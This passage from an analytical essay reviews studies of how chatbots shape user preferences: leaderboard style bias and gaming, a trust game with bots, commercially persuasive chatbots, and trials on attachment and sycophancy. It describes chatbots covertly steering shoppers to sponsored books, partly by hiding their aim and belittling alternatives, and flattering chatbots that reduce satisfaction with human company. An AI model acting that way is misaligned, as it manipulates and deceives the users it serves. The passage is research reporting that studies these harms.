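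This was partner control more than partner choice, because users couldn't get GPT-4o from a rival and had to change OpenAI's behaviour instead. They were a fairly small group of paying customers who liked the model's warmth, and OpenAI responded by building it into successors that far more people use. The 0.1 percent figure probably understates the demand for warmth, since only subscribers could choose the old model and the newer ones had copied some of its appeal.

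It is harder to say whether these users would endorse their preference on reflection. OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version in April, so the users were not asking for that version back. Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks that a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practise their social skills, but that some users might grieve for it as they would for a friend. We can't tell from the protests whether people had always wanted this kind of company or had come to need it through using GPT-4o.

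### What people vote for

Public rankings offer a larger record of what people like in a chatbot. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, which developers advertise. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, estimated how much of a model's score came from its style. They assumed that

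chance that model A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

*d* = strength of A − strength of B + *kz*

Here *z* is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and *k* is how strongly voters favour longer answers. If one answer is twice as long as the other, *z* is 1/3. With a made-up *k* of 1, the longer answer would win 58 percent of votes between equally strong models. A ranking that doesn't correct for length would count those extra wins as a sign of strength.

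Li and colleagues also controlled for headings, lists and bold text, but length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. The correction can go too far, because an answer may be longer for a good reason, such as to show the working.

Tone also affects which answers people prefer. Arena's *Sentiment Control*, a later analysis, found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54 percent of the time, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 was among the models that fell on the leaderboard once Arena allowed for tone, emojis and formatting. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to optimise for human preference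 (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A developer can also climb the rankings by testing many versions and publishing only the best result, a practice that *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents. If a developer enters ten equally good versions and chance typically moves each score by about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

Visitors to a French government site vote in a similar way when they compare two AI models' answers. In about 137,000 votes on 116 models, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) finds that bold text and a varied vocabulary are the features most consistently associated with winning. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the site, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may judge them by length, tone or formatting instead. They may also assume that a fast reply is reliable.

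Arena's voters do reward substance. Caoui used Arena's data to estimate what users want from chatbots, and attributes 61 percent of the average user's gain to improvements in the models' intelligence. For coding, the share is 71 percent. Coders may be harder to charm because they can run a program and see whether it works.

Arena now shows the style-corrected ranking by default, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also corrects for loading time. These corrections help anyone who consults a ranking, but they don't change what voters like. A firm that sells directly to those voters still gains by giving them long, cheerful answers.

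### Learning from clear results

People corrected their choices more successfully in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, in which players invested points with either a person or a bot. When the bots were labeled, players avoided them at first, but once they learned that bots gave back more, they chose bots more often than they chose people.

In the first two rounds, players chose people more often than bots, even though they expected bots to give back 13.7 points and people 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. They seem to have started with a preference for human partners that had little to do with points, and experience outweighed it. The experiment doesn't show whether that preference changed, because players might still have chosen people if both had been equally generous.

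Without labels, players confused the generous bots with people, so they picked the most profitable option in 57 percent of rounds, compared with 68 percent in groups without bots. Labels also helped players learn to expect bots to return what they promised and people to return less.

The game made learning unusually easy. Points measured exactly what players wanted, and after each round players saw what both candidates, chosen and rejected, had decided to give back, whereas a café's customers never find out how the café next door would have treated them that morning.

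### A chatbot that works for the seller

Shoppers learn much less when a chatbot is trying to sell them something. In early 2026, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026). Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers randomly chose one book in five to be "sponsored" and promoted these books in one of five ways. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

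| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Participants choosing one | Accuracy at spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade while hiding its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

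The search engine's promotion had no clear effect, since people chose sponsored books about as often as the 20 percent expected from random choice. Talking to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Only 22.3 percent of people reported noticing any bias when the chatbot openly tried to persuade them, and 14.6 percent did when it hid its aim. The accuracy figures are lower because they also depend on whether people named the right books. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent with a warning and labels could be due to chance.

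Making the other books less appealing seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored ones. When the chatbots persuaded without labels or concealment, they wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on other books. But participants' choice of a sponsored book was most strongly associated with caveats about the other books and dull descriptions of them. Salvi and colleagues did not vary these tactics separately, so they can't be sure which ones swayed people. If the tactics do work, a generous café could lose customers because a chatbot sponsored by a rival describes it accurately but without enthusiasm.

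The researchers then offered participants $1 instead of their book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no clear difference between the five groups. Salvi and colleagues infer that persuasion had produced real conviction. But most people may not have cared much which book they got, since they took $1 over books that cost $7.40 on average. People might resist persuasion more when choosing a bank, but buying a coffee matters about as little as choosing one of these books.

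Participants could change their minds after the researchers told them which books were sponsored. In the three groups that had met a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book then fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one-seventh. Most people therefore stood by their choice after learning how the chatbot had influenced it. That may have been reasonable, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were on average no worse than the others. A real seller with a poor product could have more reason to pay for promotion.

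The experiment shows that a chatbot can sway a choice, but not that it can change a person's taste. Each participant shopped only once, and nobody checked what they wanted to read a month later. Participants also didn't have time to become wary of a chatbot whose recommendations kept disappointing them.

### Whether tastes change over weeks

To detect a change of taste, researchers must question the same people more than once and compare them with people who had a different experience. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this kind with 2,028 British adults, who each talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to produce five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked,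 claimed feelings and tried hard to befriend the user.

At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people tired a little of the friendly versions and warmed to the cold ones. A developer who relied on first-day ratings would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness almost threefold. People also preferred moderate friendliness to the most intense kind, and did not find the friendlier versions more helpful.

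But people grew more attached even as the novelty wore off. The sadness they reported when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week with every version, and slightly faster with friendlier ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Friendlier versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Over the same month, people felt less and less understood by the chatbot, and their psychological and social health did not measurably improve. Kirk and colleagues compare this to wanting something more while liking it less.

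In terms of the runaway models, ψ seems negative for the pleasure people take in a friendly chatbot, since exposure to more friendliness made that friendliness less appealing. This should discourage developers from making chatbots ever friendlier. But ψ may be positive for attachment, which could keep people coming back to a chatbot they enjoy less.

A 28-day trial with OpenAI gives more direct evidence of a change in whom people want to talk to. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to discuss a personal issue with an AI and, separately, with a person.

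| Topic of daily conversations | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal matters | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Impersonal matters | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

In the trial, the share of people who would choose a person fell by about 10 percentage points among those who had discussed personal matters. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT every day, so use alone did not cause the shift. Participants could also choose both an AI and a person, so a growing interest in AI didn't force them to give up on people.

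Some of this may be learning. In two related experiments, Shi and colleagues had participants spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a stranger. Those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Afterwards, 70 percent of them said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 46 percent of those who had talked to a stranger. Talking to the AI also made AI more appealing to people who had originally asked for a person. They may still have wanted support but changed their minds about who could provide it.

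The trial has other limits. It relied on what people said they would do, and researchers didn't follow up after the daily conversations ended. It also covered only the 981 of 2,539 enrolled people who had kept up with the daily tasks.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a rise in people's standards, which would be closer to a change of taste. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot or used none. By the end, those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent no less time with other people and did not report feeling less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by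 their friends and families, and this seems to have made other people's company less satisfying.

A difference of 0.19 points is small, and the trial ended after three weeks, so the difference could later fade or grow. The researchers also chose topics on which flattery was likely to do harm, such as ending a friendship. Still, participants were comparing their friends with a chatbot that always agreed with them, much as customers used to next-day delivery lose patience with a slower shop.

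Other trials give a mixed picture. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that people felt closer to a chatbot, and told it more about themselves, with each session. This happened whether or not the chatbot was personalised, so familiarity alone may explain it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) follows up participants in a five-week trial. Those assigned to use AI socially and emotionally became more attached to it but did not report becoming more dependent. Attachment can evidently grow before people notice any loss of control, though they may never lose it.

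### Whether people can correct themselves

People who can try several sellers and keep the one that treats them best may still choose flattery. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which one they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one. Those who chose it said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful.

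The other 45.4 percent would be enough to keep plainer chatbots in business. The flatterer's majority might also shrink over time, because each conversation was very short and Kirk and colleagues found that first impressions exaggerate the appeal of a friendly manner. Free trials and quick comparisons may therefore favour charming sellers over plainer ones more than long experience does.

Complaining works best when something changes suddenly. Users could compare GPT-4o's behaviour in the last week of April 2025 with its behaviour the week before. If the model had become slightly more flattering each month for two years, they would have had no clear contrast, and their standards could have changed with it. Users who had come to need compliments would then complain when the compliments stopped.

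An owner who suspects that an AI buyer's taste has changed can ask an old copy of the buyer to judge new offers. This isn't possible with a human customer, but a firm could randomly assign half of its new customers to a flattering AI waiter and half to a plain one, then let everyone try both after six months. If the first half liked flattery more, the firm would know that its waiter had affected their preference. It could ask both groups again after a month without the flattering waiter to see whether the difference lasted. A firm that profits from flattery has little reason to run such a test, so a regulator or an independent researcher might have to.
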